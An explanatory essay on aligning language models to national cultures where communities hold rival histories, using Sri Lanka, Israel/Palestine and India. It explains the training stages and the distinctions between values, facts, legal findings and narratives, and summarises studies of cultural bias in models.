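# Whose Culture Counts When AI Models Are Aligned to Contested National Identities

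## Fitting a language model to a country, and three countries with rival histories

Cultural alignment means adjusting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that its answers fit the values, norms and knowledge of a particular society. Developers and governments usually take that society to be a country. This works fairly well for matters on which most people in a country agree, such as how to greet an elder or what to bring to a wedding. It causes problems when ethnic, religious or linguistic groups within the country, each with its own shared account of the past, disagree about what the country is and how it came about.

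Suppose a pupil in Israel asks a model what happened in 1948. For most Jewish Israelis, that was the year the country won its independence. For most Palestinians, it was the year of the Nakba, Arabic for "catastrophe", in which several hundred thousand people fled or were expelled from their homes. Statistics agencies on both sides marked the 78th anniversary in 2026. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics released population figures for Independence Day in April, according to The Times of Israel's *As Israel approaches 78th Independence Day, its population stands at 10.244 million* (2026), and the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics issued its *Press Release on the 78th Annual Commemoration of the Palestinian Nakba* (2026) a month later. About two million Palestinians hold Israeli citizenship, according to Arab News' *Number of Palestinians worldwide reaches 15.5m* (2026), so the pupil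 could come from either community.

A model built for "Israel" must use one name for the events of 1948, use both names in some order, or decline to discuss the subject. A pupil who gets no answer still learns that the country's model avoids it. The developer has chosen among these outcomes even if nobody on the team thought about 1948.

### How a model's answers take shape

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. This procedure reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If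 nine in ten passages about a war used one name for it and one in ten used another, a perfectly trained model would put about 90 per cent on the first name in that kind of passage. That ratio results from who writes, in which languages, and what ends up in the collection, without anyone picking it. At this stage, a country's culture enters the model through the choice of text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in the original training, but a few thousand examples can change the tone and stance of everything the model produces. Culture enters the model through the people who write the examples and the questions they think to include. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning as the remedy for poor cultural fit, and researchers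 have already assembled a dataset of Sri Lankan values.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a judge picks one. The developer fits a scoring rule to many such choices, usually by assuming that the odds of a judge preferring answer A to answer B equal e raised to the power of A's score minus B's. The developer then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers.

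This stage can magnify a majority preference among the judges. Suppose three quarters of them prefer answer A to answer B as an account of an event. The odds are 3 to 1, so A outscores B by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. In the standard recipe, training then multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by 3^(1/β), where β is a setting that holds the model close to its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common value, the multiplier is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. A model that began with even odds would almost never give B, although a quarter of the judges preferred it. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum but moves the odds in the same direction, so the choice of judges matters a good deal. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that when Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American opinion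 polls in 2023, the models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans.

The last way to fit a model to a country is through the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it. The prompt includes the user's question and often a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service, which the user never sees. This is the easiest method because it changes none of the model's internal numbers. The company can add a line saying that the user lives in Kenya, or the user can mention it. The language of the question is also a cue. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's cultural fit depended on the languages in its pretraining text, the language of the prompt and the prompt's wording.

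Their own experiment suggests that a model can register a cue internally with little effect on its answers. They had Gemma 3 4b, an open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles in the persona of British or Chinese academics. A simple classifier could tell the two nationalities apart from the model's internal activity about 97 per cent of the time, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of the finished texts found no significant difference. The experiment used one small model and a genre with rigid conventions, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot talking about history.

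### Why models need adjusting at all

Unadjusted models lean towards the West. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with large international values surveys and found that all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* traces this to pretraining on mostly English text from the internet. Naming a country in the prompt improved the fit for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in the later models, but some of the Western lean remained.

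Newer models show a similar lean when they give personal advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage and a married woman's career. Two other models scored each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria.

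Japan's gap ran the other way, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to dated stereotypes in the training text. It could also arise because Japan has the highest individualism score of the ten countries, so advice that hardly varied from country to country would fall below it anyway. The method also treats a point on the advice scale as equal to a point on a rescaled survey question, and it has to use a question about divorce as a proxy for arranged marriage. The figures are therefore better for roughly ranking the countries than for measuring the size of each gap.

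"Western" only loosely describes the cultural default of language models. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten unlabelled answers representing ten groups of societies. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random choice. Models chose the answers for the Middle East and North Africa 5.8 per cent of the time and those for Eastern Europe 5.6 per cent. But they chose the "Anglo" answers, which include those of the United States, only 11.3 per cent of the time, slightly less than the Sub-Saharan African answers at 11.5 per cent. Human reviewers checked the answers, but an OpenAI model wrote them from descriptions of each group, so the "Nordic" answers are partly that model's portrayal of what a Nordic person would advise.

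How far a model leans also depends on how the model is tested. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models on scenarios with two defensible choices, varying the role, the topic and, for eleven models, the language. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The models' ranking was much more stable, so a claim that one model is more secular or more traditional than another is more reliable than any single score.

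Governments have practical reasons to care, because a model fluent in the local language can still apply foreign norms when it screens job applicants or deals with customers. Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded "sovereign LLM" programmes that aim to end this dependence on foreign norms. Companies have also begun to offer national versions of their chatbots.

Most of this work measures success against the country as a whole. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves four models towards that country's answers on 101 survey questions. It treats India as a single case, in Hindi, as Jeripity Venkata does, though more than half of Indians have another mother tongue. A national average can be a fair target for advice about careers, but it makes less sense for questions about who founded the nation and who wronged whom.

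### Three countries

Sri Lanka has 21.8 million people, of whom 74.1 per cent are Sinhalese, 12.3 per cent Sri Lankan Tamils, 10.5 per cent Moors or Muslims, and 2.7 per cent Indian or Hill-Country Tamils, whose ancestors the British brought over as plantation labourers, according to the Department of Census and Statistics' *Census of Population and Housing 2024* (2025). Most Sinhalese are Buddhists and most Tamils are Hindus. Sinhala Buddhists commonly hold that the island has sheltered Buddhism for more than two thousand years, and that a single state survived a war (1983–2009) against Tamil separatists, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE). Tamil nationalists commonly hold that the Tamils are a people with a homeland in the north and east, and that the war grew out of their exclusion after independence, first by the "Sinhala Only" language policy of 1956 and then by the 1972 constitution,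 which gave Buddhism the foremost place. That clause is now Article 9 of the present constitution. Silva, in *Sinhala Buddhist Nationalism and Political Legitimacy in Contemporary Sri Lanka*, cites a 2024 survey in which 90 per cent of Buddhists wanted to keep it, while Hindus and Muslims typically opposed giving Buddhism priority. Kadirgamar and Ulakentheran, in *Workings of Power and Alliances of Resistance in Sri Lanka*, warn against considering only these two accounts. The LTTE evicted the Muslims of the north in 1990, and Hill-Country Tamils who moved there became bonded labourers on the land of other Tamils, so neither group fits easily into either account.

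In Israel/Palestine, who forms the majority depends on which territory is counted. Ynet (2026) reports the Israeli bureau's September figures of 7.83 million Jews and "others" (a category that includes non-Arab Christians and people with no registered religion) and 2.17 million Arabs, or 78.3 and 21.7 per cent of the population excluding foreign nationals. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics counts 3.43 million Palestinians in the West Bank and 2.13 million in Gaza. Including those in Israel, it counts 7.4 million in what it calls historic Palestine, slightly fewer than the number of Jews and others. Its *Conditions of the Palestinian Population* (2026) gives a lower figure for Arabs in Israel than the Israeli bureau does, 1.86 million, partly because Israel counts the Arabs of East Jerusalem as its own residents and the Palestinian bureau counts them in the West Bank. Jewish Israelis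 commonly describe a people who returned to their ancient homeland after centuries of exile and persecution, founded a state in 1948, and have had to defend it ever since against neighbours and armed groups that rejected it. Palestinians commonly describe a people long settled in their homeland who lost most of it in 1948 and have lived since then with exile, military occupation and the continuing loss of land. Some members of each community disagree with its common account.

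India's last completed census, in 2011, found that Hindus made up 79.8 per cent of the population and Muslims 14.2, according to NDTV's *Here are 10 points from the Religious Census 2011*. The next headcount is due in February 2027, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). Pew Research Center's *Religious composition table* (2025) gives 2020 estimates of 79.4 per cent Hindus, 15.2 per cent Muslims and 2.2 per cent Christians, with Buddhists, Sikhs, Jains and others making up the rest. The modern state began with the Partition of 1947, which divided British India into Hindu-majority India and Muslim-majority Pakistan and led millions of people to migrate along religious lines. In the Hindu nationalist account, India is an ancient Hindu civilisation that recovered its freedom after centuries of Muslim and then British rule, and its public life should reflect that heritage.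 In the pluralist account, people of many faiths made India together, Muslims as much as Hindus, and the secular constitution holds them together. Many Hindus hold the pluralist view, so the disagreement is not simply between religions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 29,999 adults, summarised by the magazine IDR (2021), 84 per cent linked being "truly Indian" with respect for all religions, though people on both sides of the argument could agree to that and still tell the nation's history differently.

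A developer building a model for any of these countries has to decide whose accounts of history it should learn, which means choosing whose texts, examples and judgements go into it and in what proportions. The developer also has to decide how the model should answer when those accounts conflict, since a model that has learned every community's history may still give the majority's version to whoever asks.

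## What the dispute is about: values, facts, legal findings and national narratives

Suppose a developer gathers texts about the end of the war in 2009 from every community in Sri Lanka. The texts differ on how many civilians died, whether the army committed war crimes, whether keeping the country whole justified the suffering, and where the story of the war should begin. People use the word "culture" for all of this, but the number of deaths is a factual question that an opinion poll cannot settle, while whether national unity matters more than self-government is a value judgment that archives cannot settle either.

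A value is a view about what matters or how people should live, such as the view that the young should defer to their elders. Argument sometimes changes people's values, but people who agree on every fact can still hold different values. How many people hold a value is a question of fact, which researchers can study with a survey. "Most Sri Lankans think the young should defer to their elders" is a claim about what Sri Lankans think, and it could be false even if deference is good.

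An empirical claim is about past or present facts, such as how many people died in a war. Records, graves, satellite images and witnesses can settle it. If this evidence is too weak, the answer is unknown, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion, and a figure can be wrong even if most people believe it.

A legal or moral classification places facts under a term such as genocide, occupation or terrorism. Settling one requires the facts, a definition and somebody with the authority to apply it. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part, so two lawyers can agree on the facts of every death and still disagree about whether the killings were genocide. A court with jurisdiction can decide the legal question, while a commission of inquiry can only give a reasoned opinion. "Terrorism" is harder to settle because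 states have never agreed on one definition. Moral judgements can also persist after a ruling. For example, people who accept that a court rightly acquitted a general for lack of evidence may still think the general did a great wrong.

A national narrative is a story of a nation's past that selects, orders and names events and assigns responsibility for them. Evidence can show that a statement in the narrative is false, that a causal link has no support, or that the teller left out an event that would change the listener's conclusion. Historians can prefer one narrative to another on these grounds, but evidence alone does not determine where a story should begin or whose suffering belongs at its centre. Communities settle those questions politically, if at all.

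### What goes into a national narrative

Ernest Renan gave the classic account of what nations forget in *What is a Nation?* (1882), a lecture at the Sorbonne. He argued that the members of a nation must have much in common and must also have forgotten much. Rulers create unity by force, and in France nearly a century of terror joined the south to the north. Because historical research brings such violence back to light, Renan thought its progress often threatens the nation. He thought French citizens had forgotten the thirteenth-century massacres in the south and St Bartholomew's Day, when Catholics slaughtered Protestants in 1572.

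A century later Benedict Anderson, in *Imagined Communities* (1991 edition), observed that Renan did not explain St Bartholomew's Day in this passage because every French reader had learned about it at school. Yet the French had "forgotten" that the killers and the killed had not thought of themselves as fellow Frenchmen. The name of the day mentions neither Catholics nor Protestants, and it makes a religious war seem like a conflict among countrymen. Anderson found the same effect in the name of the American "Civil War". He argued that if the Confederacy had kept its independence, people would now remember that war under a much less brotherly name.

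Anderson also notes that nations, unlike people, have no clearly identifiable birth. Anyone who tells a nation's story therefore has to choose a starting date, and that choice often determines who appears to have acted first.

In *On Collective Memory*, the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued that people reconstruct the past from the standpoint of the present rather than storing it intact. *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, a chapter published after his death, adds that each group has its own memory, which lasts only as long as the group does. There are therefore many collective memories, whereas historians aim for a single record that puts no group's viewpoint first. A group's memory also emphasises continuity, because members use it to recognise themselves as the same people over time. The common Sinhala Buddhist, Jewish Israeli and Palestinian national narratives all stress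 this continuity.

Halbwachs mostly had smaller groups in mind, such as families, professions and villages, and thought the nation too remote from daily life to shape most people's memories. He made an exception for rare events that change every citizen's life at once. The wars of 1948 and 2009 were such events, at least for the communities that lived through them. A language model, however, belongs to none of these groups and can reproduce any of their memories, depending on the prompt. For instance, Guey, Zhang and colleagues found in *Same question, different history* (2026) that the language of a question changes which inventors a model names.

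### Two true accounts of 1948

Israeli and Palestinian historians dispute a great deal about 1948, but most would accept the following, give or take the exact numbers:

1. In 1947 Jews made up about a third of the population of Palestine, which Britain then governed. Their share had been about 11 per cent in 1922, and many had come to escape persecution in Europe.
2. On 29 November 1947 the United Nations General Assembly recommended a Jewish state on about 55 per cent of the land and an Arab state on most of the rest.
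3. The Jewish leadership accepted the plan. The Palestinian Arab leadership and the Arab states rejected it.
4. Fighting between Arabs and Jews in Palestine began the next day. In April 1948 Jewish fighters killed about 100 villagers at Deir Yassin, and Arab fighters killed nearly 80 people in a Jewish medical convoy in Jerusalem.
5. Israel declared independence on 14 May 1948. The armies of Egypt, Transjordan, Syria and Iraq entered the country the next day.
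6. About 700,000 Palestinians lost their homes. Some fled, and Jewish forces, later the Israeli army, expelled others. Israel did not let most of them return.
7. About 6,000 Israelis died, or nearly 1 per cent of the country's Jews.
8. The armistices of 1949 left Israel with about 78 per cent of the land, Jordan with the West Bank and Egypt with Gaza. No Palestinian state came into being.

An Israeli teacher could build this account from the list. Jews came to Palestine to escape persecution in Europe. In 1947 the United Nations recommended one state for Jews and another for Arabs. Jewish leaders accepted the plan, Arab leaders refused it, and fighting began the next day. When Israel declared independence, four Arab armies entered the country. Nearly 1% of its Jewish population died in the war, and the state survived.

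A Palestinian teacher could build another narrative. In 1922 Jews were about a tenth of the people of Palestine. In 1947, when they were a third, the United Nations recommended giving them more than half of the land, and the Palestinians rejected the plan. In April 1948 Jewish fighters killed about 100 villagers at Deir Yassin. By the end of the war some 700,000 Palestinians had lost their homes, and most could never return. Israel held 78 per cent of the land, and the Palestinians had no state.

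Every sentence in both accounts is true, so the two could be joined into one longer account without contradiction. They conflict in what they lead a listener to conclude. The Israeli account begins with persecution in Europe and omits the refugees, so the war looks like an attack on a people who had agreed to share the land. The Palestinian account begins with a country where Jews were a small minority and omits the Arab armies and the convoy, so the war looks like a dispossession. Both include the rejection of the UN plan, which the Israeli teacher sees as the cause of the war and the Palestinian teacher sees as the natural response to an unfair offer. The names "War of Independence" and "Nakba" sum up the two accounts.

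Some of these conclusions depend on further empirical claims, such as the claim that Jewish leaders planned the expulsions in advance. The Israeli historian Benny Morris, working from Israeli archives, found many expulsions but no single master plan behind them. Ilan Pappé, also an Israeli historian, argues that a military plan of March 1948, Plan Dalet, was a blueprint for ethnic cleansing. More documents could narrow that disagreement, but they could not settle the moral question of how much blame the rejection of the partition plan deserves compared with the refusal to let the refugees return.

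Checking sentences one at a time does not prevent this kind of one-sidedness. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight facts, and all of them would pass a fact-check.

News coverage involves the same sort of selection, and developers train models on news. Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected about 22,000 articles on the Israel-Palestine war published between October 2023 and February 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain and the Middle East. They excluded Israeli and Palestinian outlets to see how outsiders covered the war. They used a language model to identify blaming or demonising passages in a sample of 9,000 articles, and found that outlets in the three regions differed substantially over who the assailants and victims were. They checked the model's output only by reading some of it, so there is stronger evidence that the regions differed than there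 is for how much.

### What happens when people ask a model for five facts

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, gave 25 language models a very similar task. They asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, including the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They repeated each request 100 times, each time adding a description of a different American, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. A program then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the answers in pairs. The similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A model's score on a topic is the average similarity over all pairs, so a high score means that it gave everyone much the same answer.

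The Israeli-Palestinian conflict produced the widest spread of scores, from 0.488 for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 0.918 for Grok-3. Much of the spread comes from missing answers, so it is weaker evidence that some models tailor the history of the conflict to the listener far more than others do. Mistral Medium 3.1 returned 48 errors on this topic, and Mistral Saba, which had the next lowest score, returned 19. Without those two models, the range shrinks from 0.43 to 0.19, narrower than the 0.24 range for American housing costs, which also had the lowest average score of any topic.

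The errors may themselves be a finding. Of the 95 errors in the experiment, 67 occurred on this topic, and all 67 came from the two Mistral models. Banyas and colleagues suspect that the models may have been trained or configured to avoid it, but say that confirming this would require further study.

The researchers' most telling evidence is a pair of answers from one model family, Qwen-3. One stressed that Arab leaders had rejected the UN partition plan. The other stressed that Jewish and Arab national movements both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the first would have a different idea of who was responsible than someone who read only the second. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, or whether the persona caused it. For most models, answers varied more across personas than across 100 repetitions of one persona,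 but the researchers tested this only on the topic of genetically modified food.

A high score does not show that a model is fair either, because a model that gave every user the Israeli account, or every user the Palestinian account, would score close to 1. The personas were all American, so the experiment also cannot show what a model would tell a pupil in Haifa or Ramallah.

### The last months of Sri Lanka's war

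By early 2009 the Sri Lankan army had driven the LTTE and a large number of Tamil civilians into a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. The army announced victory on 18 May. In a 2011 report to the UN Secretary-General, a panel of three experts said it could not rule out as many as 40,000 civilian deaths in the final months, and that government shelling had caused most of them. It also found credible allegations that the LTTE had held civilians as a human shield and shot people who tried to escape. The panel did not visit Sri Lanka, and 40,000 was the upper end of what it thought possible, though people often repeat it as a count.

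Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence responded in *Humanitarian Operation* (2011), which maintained that troops had followed a "Zero Civilian casualty" policy but conceded that some casualties had been unavoidable in a battle of this size against an opponent who endangered civilians. The ministry also claimed that its forces had not used artillery on populated areas. Human Rights Watch replied in *Sri Lanka* (2011) that considerable evidence showed they had. Defence Secretary Gotabaya Rajapaksa then announced an official count of civilian deaths to answer the allegations, according to JURIST's *Sri Lanka investigating civilian casualties from civil war* (2011). The figures that followed in 2012 put deaths in the war's final phase at roughly 9,000, without separating civilians from fighters. The disagreement over whether the figure is 9,000 or 40,000 is empirical, and better evidence could resolve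 it.

Even the number of times the government had admitted civilian deaths was in dispute. Human Rights Watch called the ministry's concession the first, whereas Daily FT, in *Sri Lanka concedes avoiding civilian casualties was “impossible”*, called it the second. Daily FT counted admissions that civilians had died in the assault, while Human Rights Watch counted admissions that government forces had caused civilian deaths. In its sentence about unavoidable casualties, the ministry did not state who caused them.

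The legal question is whether either side committed war crimes or crimes against humanity. The UN panel found credible allegations against both that would amount to such crimes if proven, but the panel was not a court, and no international court has tried the case. Many Tamil organisations call the killings genocide. The government rejects that, and the panel made no finding of genocide. Part of the disagreement over war crimes concerns the legal test. The ministry wrote that its forces used force "proportionate to the threat they faced". Under the laws of war, however, proportionality depends on whether the civilian harm expected from an attack was excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a grave threat does not by itself make the shelling of a particular place lawful.

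People who agreed on the facts and the law could still differ over values. Some would accept many deaths to end a 25-year war, and others would not. They might also disagree about whether a single state was worth preserving against the wishes of those who wanted to leave.

The ministry's narrative is easy to analyse because most of its choices are explicit. It calls the campaign a "Humanitarian Operation". The summary opens with three decades of LTTE terror and dates the operation itself from July 2006, when the LTTE closed a sluice gate and cut off water to civilians. It does not mention "Sinhala Only" or the 1972 constitution. It blames the LTTE for the war and says the group repeatedly refused peace, leaving the government "no resort" but to fight. It describes the dead as "Sri Lankans of all ethnicities", much as the victims of the St Bartholomew's Day massacre came to be described as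 Frenchmen.

Tamil nationalists usually start their account of the war decades earlier, with the language policy of 1956 or the anti-Tamil riots of 1983. Many refer to the war's last months by the name of Mullivaikkal, the village where the fighting ended, and mourn their dead on 18 May, the date the ministry says Sri Lanka defeated the LTTE.

### The demolition of the Babri Masjid

On 6 December 1992 a crowd of Hindu activists tore down the Babri Masjid, a sixteenth-century mosque in the north Indian town of Ayodhya. The mosque stood on a site many Hindus revere as the birthplace of the god Ram. The riots that followed across India killed about 2,000 people, most of them Muslims. Nobody seriously disputes these facts. The contested empirical question is whether the mosque's builders destroyed a temple to make room for it.

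India's Supreme Court addressed that question in November 2019, when it decided who owned the land. Government archaeologists had dug at the site in 2003, and the judges accepted that the mosque stood on the remains of a large non-Islamic building from about the twelfth century. But they held that the excavation did not show that anyone had demolished a temple to build the mosque. About four centuries separated the two buildings, with little evidence of what happened in between.

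The five judges unanimously awarded the site for a Hindu temple and ordered the authorities to give Muslims five acres elsewhere in the town. They based the decision on evidence of possession, writing that neither faith nor archaeology could establish title. They found that Hindus had worshipped continuously in the outer courtyard, while the Muslim side had not proved exclusive possession of the inner one before 1857. They also held that the demolition was a serious breach of the law, and that Muslims had been wrongly deprived of the mosque as early as 1949, when Hindus placed idols of Ram inside it. In 2020 a trial court acquitted all 32 surviving defendants of conspiring to destroy the mosque. A model can therefore state accurately that the demolition was illegal, that the land now belongs to a temple trust, and that no court has convicted anyone of planning the demolition, though different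 communities tend to cite different parts of this record.

The belief that Ram was born at the site does not fit clearly under any of the four headings. The judges accepted that Hindus sincerely held the belief and declined to rule on whether it was true, much as a pollster would treat a value. The questions of value include how much weight a secular state should give to the majority's attachment to a holy place, and whether a wrong from the sixteenth century, if there was one, could justify taking a building from people alive today.

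Hindu nationalists begin the story with an invader destroying a temple, call the mosque "the disputed structure", and describe the new temple, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi helped consecrate in January 2024, as a recovery. Many Muslims and pluralist Hindus begin in 1949 or 1992, call the building a mosque, and describe what happened as the defeat of the constitution's promise to treat all faiths alike. Both sides can cite the Supreme Court, because its judgment settled who owns the land without choosing between these stories.

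### The objection that all history is narrative

Some historians would call these distinctions too neat. Hayden White, whose *Metahistory* Anderson draws on, argued that historians shape the same events into tragedy, comedy or romance, and that the events do not dictate the choice. If so, Halbwachs's idea of a single record in which no fact outranks another looks doubtful. Halbwachs himself conceded that historians divide the past in ways that people at the time would not have recognised, since nobody ever announced that the Hundred Years War was starting that day. Even a death toll depends on someone choosing a start date, an end date, an area and a definition of a civilian. If every fact is already part of a story, a developer can only choose among stories, and might as well choose the one that most citizens prefer.

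White's point about plots is largely right, but that conclusion does not follow from it. The definition determines what is counted. Once people agree on the dates, the area and who counts as a civilian, the number who died does not depend on who is counting. Facts can also force people to change a narrative they would rather keep. In 2011 the Sri Lankan ministry kept the operation's name and the narrative's starting point and culprit, but still had to concede that civilians had died.

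In the same document, the ministry dates the LTTE's killing of 147 worshippers at a mosque in Kattankudy to 1995, but it happened in August 1990. The year is a question of fact, which anyone with a newspaper archive can settle without taking a view on the war. Whether to call the killers "terrorists" is a question of classification, and whether the massacre belongs in a two-paragraph history of the conflict is a question of narrative. One sentence can raise all three questions, so it helps to ask them separately.

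The objection does show that a model cannot avoid narrative by sticking to facts. Someone who asks why the war happened wants an answer of a few paragraphs, and whoever trains the model influences which facts the answer includes and which come first. Including all eight facts about 1948 would remove the worst omissions, but the answer would still have to start with one of them.

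## Who belongs to a national culture

Developers who want to fit a model to "the culture of Sri Lanka" must decide whose culture that is before they can run a survey, collect texts or hire judges. Deciding who counts is the unit problem. Developers rarely write out a list of these people. They rely on a stand-in, an easily observed feature that roughly picks out the people they have in mind, such as living under a particular government, holding its passport, living on a stretch of land, speaking a language or following a religion. Most of these stand-ins would pick out nearly the same people in Japan but very different groups in Sri Lanka, Israel/Palestine and India, where choosing a stand-in often means taking a position in the national dispute.

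### Language and religion

Language is an unreliable guide to which group a person belongs to, though it is easy to use because every text and question is written in one. A developer in Colombo might assume that Sinhala text comes from Sinhalese people and Tamil text from Tamils. But The Asia Foundation's *National Values Survey Sri Lanka 2011* explains that most of Sri Lanka's Muslims speak Tamil as their mother tongue and are not Tamils. Going by the 2024 census, Muslims would make up about two fifths of the people this developer classed as Tamil. Whether these Muslims are Tamils has been a political question for well over a century. In the 1880s the Tamil politician Ponnambalam Ramanathan argued that the island's Moors were Tamils who had adopted Islam. His argument weakened Muslims' claim to a seat of their own in the colonial legislature, and Muslim leaders rejected it.

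The two groups also give different answers to the same questions. In a 2011 survey of 5,553 people by The Asia Foundation, a non-profit based in San Francisco, 90 per cent of Buddhists thought that people of all religions were treated equally in the market for government jobs, compared with 66 per cent of Muslims and 45 per cent of Hindus. Pooling Muslims and Hindus as "Tamil speakers" would give about 53 per cent, which describes neither group. Another drawback of Tamil text is that most of it on the internet probably comes from people who have never lived in Sri Lanka, because India has more than ten times as many Tamil speakers.

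Grouping people by religion separates Muslims from Tamils, but it puts Sinhalese and Tamil Catholics together, though they may have very different memories of the war. Even a sensible grouping does not guarantee equally good information about each group. The Asia Foundation interviewed about as many Hindus as Buddhists, although Buddhists outnumber Hindus five to one. But when asked whether the country was heading in the right direction, 43 per cent of Hindus refused to answer or were unsure, compared with 7 per cent of Buddhists. Interviewers also could not get into some parts of the mostly Tamil Northern Province.

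*LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) criticises developers for assuming that more than 420 million Arabic speakers, spread across many countries, have one culture. One widely used test of "Arabic culture" contains over 8,000 true-or-false statements written by an OpenAI model. It labels as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes, although this is common in Beirut and Tunis. Arabic speakers also disagree about who is an Arab. Keleg notes that the Wikipedia article on Arabs in Egyptian Arabic leaves out Egyptians, while the one in Standard Arabic defines Arabs more broadly.

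Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, compared the effects of language and country on models' answers. They put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models, asking them to answer as, or on behalf of, people from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 46.5 per cent of the time when asked in English and 66.5 per cent when asked in Arabic. Their answers for Iraq and Sudan, for example, were nearly identical, although the human survey data show real differences among the 14 countries.

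Some matching is inevitable when a question offers only a few answers, so the rise from English to Arabic is more informative than either figure alone. Many of the models are also weaker in Arabic than in English, which could make their answers cruder for reasons unrelated to culture. But the researchers found a likely mechanism inside three open models. Some components responded to nearly every Arabic prompt, regardless of the country it named, while those that tracked individual countries were much less reliable. ALLaM-7B, a model built mainly for Arabic, merged the countries on only 22.6 per cent of questions, so better training in a language may reduce the problem.

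### Citizenship and territory

Citizenship has the advantage of a legal definition, but it divides Palestinians into several groups. Palestinian citizens of Israel, roughly one in eight Palestinians worldwide, vote in Israeli elections and carry Israeli passports. Most Palestinians in East Jerusalem are permanent residents of Israel without citizenship. Those in the rest of the West Bank live under Israeli military occupation, and the Palestinian Authority runs some of their towns and services. Neither they nor Palestinians in Gaza can vote for the Israeli parliament. Among refugees and their descendants abroad, most of those in Jordan are Jordanian citizens, while most of those in Lebanon have no citizenship.

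Aligning a model to "Israeli citizens" would include Palestinians in Haifa but exclude their cousins in Ramallah. It would also include several hundred thousand Israeli settlers in the West Bank, but not the Palestinians in the next village. Defining the group by territory would include both the settlers and their neighbours, but somebody would have to choose the borders, which are at the centre of the conflict. Territory also leaves out people abroad, and each community regards some people who have never lived in the country as members. Israel's Law of Return entitles Jews anywhere to immigrate and become citizens, and Palestinian refugees claim a right to return to the places their families left in 1948.

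Researchers have to settle these questions when they collect data. Zahraei and colleagues include Palestine as one of their 16 countries but not Israel, which leaves Palestinian citizens of Israel without an obvious category. Larger regions can be just as misleading. PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, was designed to cover many cultures, but Keleg found that only 51 of its 1,500 participants lived in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel. Anyone who used their ratings to represent "the Middle East" would mostly be using the ratings of people in Israel.

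### One India or several

The difficulty with India is different, because most Indians have an undisputed claim to be Indian. Their practices vary so much that a model asked about "India" has to favour some Indians' practices over others'.

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, from gifts to traffic. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and the answers matched on 52 of them, or 39.4 per cent. The regions differed, for example, on when shops most often offer discounts. Participants from the North, West and Centre named Diwali, those from the South named Diwali and Pongal, and those from the East named Durga Puja.

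The researchers then tested which regions' practices eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treated as Indian. They used 79 questions to which the regions had given at least three different answers, and offered those answers as options without naming the regions. Each model answered every question 30 times, with the options shuffled. All eight chose answers from the Central region 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected, and answers from the North 1.14 to 1.32 times as often. The models chose answers from the West about 0.73 times as often as expected, and answers from the East about 0.82 times as often.

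Five people cannot represent a region of hundreds of millions, and they came from an online research platform that draws mostly English-speaking, well-connected Indians. The matching rule was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. The 39.4 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate. The lean towards the Centre and North is more convincing because it appears in all eight models, but its size depends on the expected rate, which gives each region equal weight. A developer who weighted regions by population would expect the most populous ones to come up more often.

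Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the lean mainly to Hindi, the main language of the North and Centre, which dominates Indian-language text on the web. Assamese, Odia and Kannada have between a tenth and a hundredth as much text as Hindi. The researchers also cite Bollywood, which they place in the North and Centre. But its studios are in Mumbai, in the West, the region the models chose least, so any effect must come from the films' language and stories.

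Even when the researchers named the region before each question, with a phrase such as "In South India", only 13 to 21 per cent of the models' answers were fully correct. Most of the rest were partly correct, usually because the models added material that the participants had not mentioned.

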